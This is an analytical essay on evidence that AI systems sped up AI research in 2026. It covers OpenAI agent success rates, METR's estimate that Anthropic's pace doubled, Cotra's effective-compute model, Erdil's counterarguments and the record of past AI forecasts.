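AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors, which favors acceleration. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, the rate of progress can keep rising even if compute and the number of researchers grow no faster than before.

Much of the evidence comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its coding agents completed research tasks on their own in 2026:

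| Estimated time for a person | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI concluded that people remained central to its research.

These figures help explain why observers disagree about the pace. Agents can get much better at occasionally finishing long tasks while hardly becoming more reliable on short ones. Applying METR's time-horizon formula to the table, using the midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and just over two hours in October. The doubling time is therefore about five months, close to METR's own trend. The 80% horizon, however, rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are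 uncertain because they use only two numbers per month, and the 80% values are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than any in the table. But the slow rise in the 80% horizon is consistent with Naam's finding, also based on an 80% success rate, that OpenAI's agents were improving far more slowly than forecasts predicted.

Other figures measure activity more than progress. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. That was 62% more than in September. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

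Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure from a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered such answers very weak evidence. They came from informal polls that took little effort to answer, and speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds, including its small sample and question framing.

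### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, which estimates that the pace doubled, is the best outside evidence of such a feedback loop. The cause of this increase is important for forecasting. According to a passage quoted by thezvi, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and judged that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's tentative figure for that contribution as about 80%. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

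Anthropic's cuts to the report keep outsiders from properly checking this attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for those who saw it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could help other companies go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

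The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to a ladder, which records the first system to take a step, whoever builds it. The median wait in the simple forecast would fall from 1.6 years to 1.1 if the rate of steps rose 1.4-fold, and to about nine months if the rate doubled. Both calculations assume that capability steps speed up in proportion to benchmark scores, which nobody has shown.

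### What a doubled pace requires

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. She works at METR but did not take part in the study.

It starts from the idea that a model's capability depends on effective compute, the product of training compute and the efficiency of the software:

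effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

The growth rates of training compute and software add up. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four without faster growth in training compute, software's contribution must triple to three units. If software already contributed two of three units, doubling the total to six would require it to contribute five, a factor of 2.5. Cotra allows that part of the acceleration may have other causes and uses a range of two to three.

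Next, better software comes from two inputs, research labour and the compute for experiments. In a simple economic model in which both are equally important,

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Making software progress two to three times as fast with the same experiment compute takes four to nine times as much labour, because the speed of progress scales with the square root of labour.

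The last stage allows for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, and each later improvement takes more work to find. Cotra estimates that after several months at the faster pace, AI has to multiply research labour by roughly ten. This means each researcher thinks, types and does everything else ten times as fast. Giving every researcher a team of ten would not be equivalent, because people in a team get in one another's way.

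Cotra notes that a factor of ten roughly matches the factor of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The match is limited evidence, because METR considered those reports very weak evidence and Cotra says that a factor well above or below ten is plausible.

Cotra's result also depends on the equal weight she gives to labour. In an interview with Patel, Erdil argued that growing compute had driven much of the past software progress by letting researchers run more and larger experiments. If software progress rose only with the cube root of labour, doubling or tripling it would take 8 or 27 times as much labour, even before diminishing returns. Someone who holds that view should doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration, or conclude that it is helping researchers even more than Cotra thinks.

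Cotra warns in a subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, the research labour added by better models has to keep outweighing diminishing returns. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in that conclusion.

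Erdil also questioned the tasks that researchers use to test AI systems on research. In 2025 he called METR's tasks too artificial because each was self-contained and had a clear measure of success. One task, for example, was to repair a model whose weights someone had scrambled. Real projects involve large bodies of existing code and vague instructions. Every AI-designed test in METR's November update failed, which fits his view. If choosing the right problem remains a human task, it could become the bottleneck as everything else speeds up.

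It is hard to tell when AI-driven acceleration has crossed even a formal threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets one at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. According to Cotra, the company wrote in its stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but she thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

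### The record of forecasts

People who have forecast AI milestones have missed in both directions, and some expected too much too soon. In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu recalled that in 2017 someone who is now very senior at Anthropic advised people against starting a PhD because AI would have automated everyone's work by the time they finished. Most of those doctorates would have ended by about 2023. Patel recalled asking Amodei about AGI in 2023 and being told it was two or perhaps three years away. By 2026, when the three years ran out, AI systems were proving theorems but still depended on people to direct their research.

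Others expected too little progress. AlphaGo beat a professional about a decade earlier than many people had predicted, and Cotra soon decided that her January 2026 forecast for time horizons was much too low. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's range starts at 1.3, where Greenblatt's ends, so his forecast may have been only slightly too low.

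These examples can't show which kind of error is more common, because people remember striking failures more than forecasts that were roughly right. A fair record would require grading every prediction on a list fixed in advance. It would also require clear definitions, since a forecast of "AGI in three years" can be right or wrong depending on what AGI means.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, illustrates the difficulty. It describes a rapid advance towards superintelligence in enough detail to compare with later events, but in November 2026 two commentators disagreed about whether events were keeping pace with it. One, thezvi, wrote that Anthropic's research speed had doubled several months earlier than the scenario projected. The other, Naam, wrote that the tasks AI could complete in real work at OpenAI and Google were much shorter than projected, and that the gap was widening.

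Both could be right, because they checked different predictions. The doubling refers to scores on tasks with clear answers, while Naam looked at messier everyday work. The scenario's later steps could still arrive early if AI research depends mostly on tasks with clear answers, but they will probably be late if it depends mostly on messier work.

Several current forecasts can be tested soon. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If both dates pass without such a system, the fastest forecasts will have failed, but that won't make Erdil's forecast of 2045 correct, because a system that arrived two years late would still come long before 2045.
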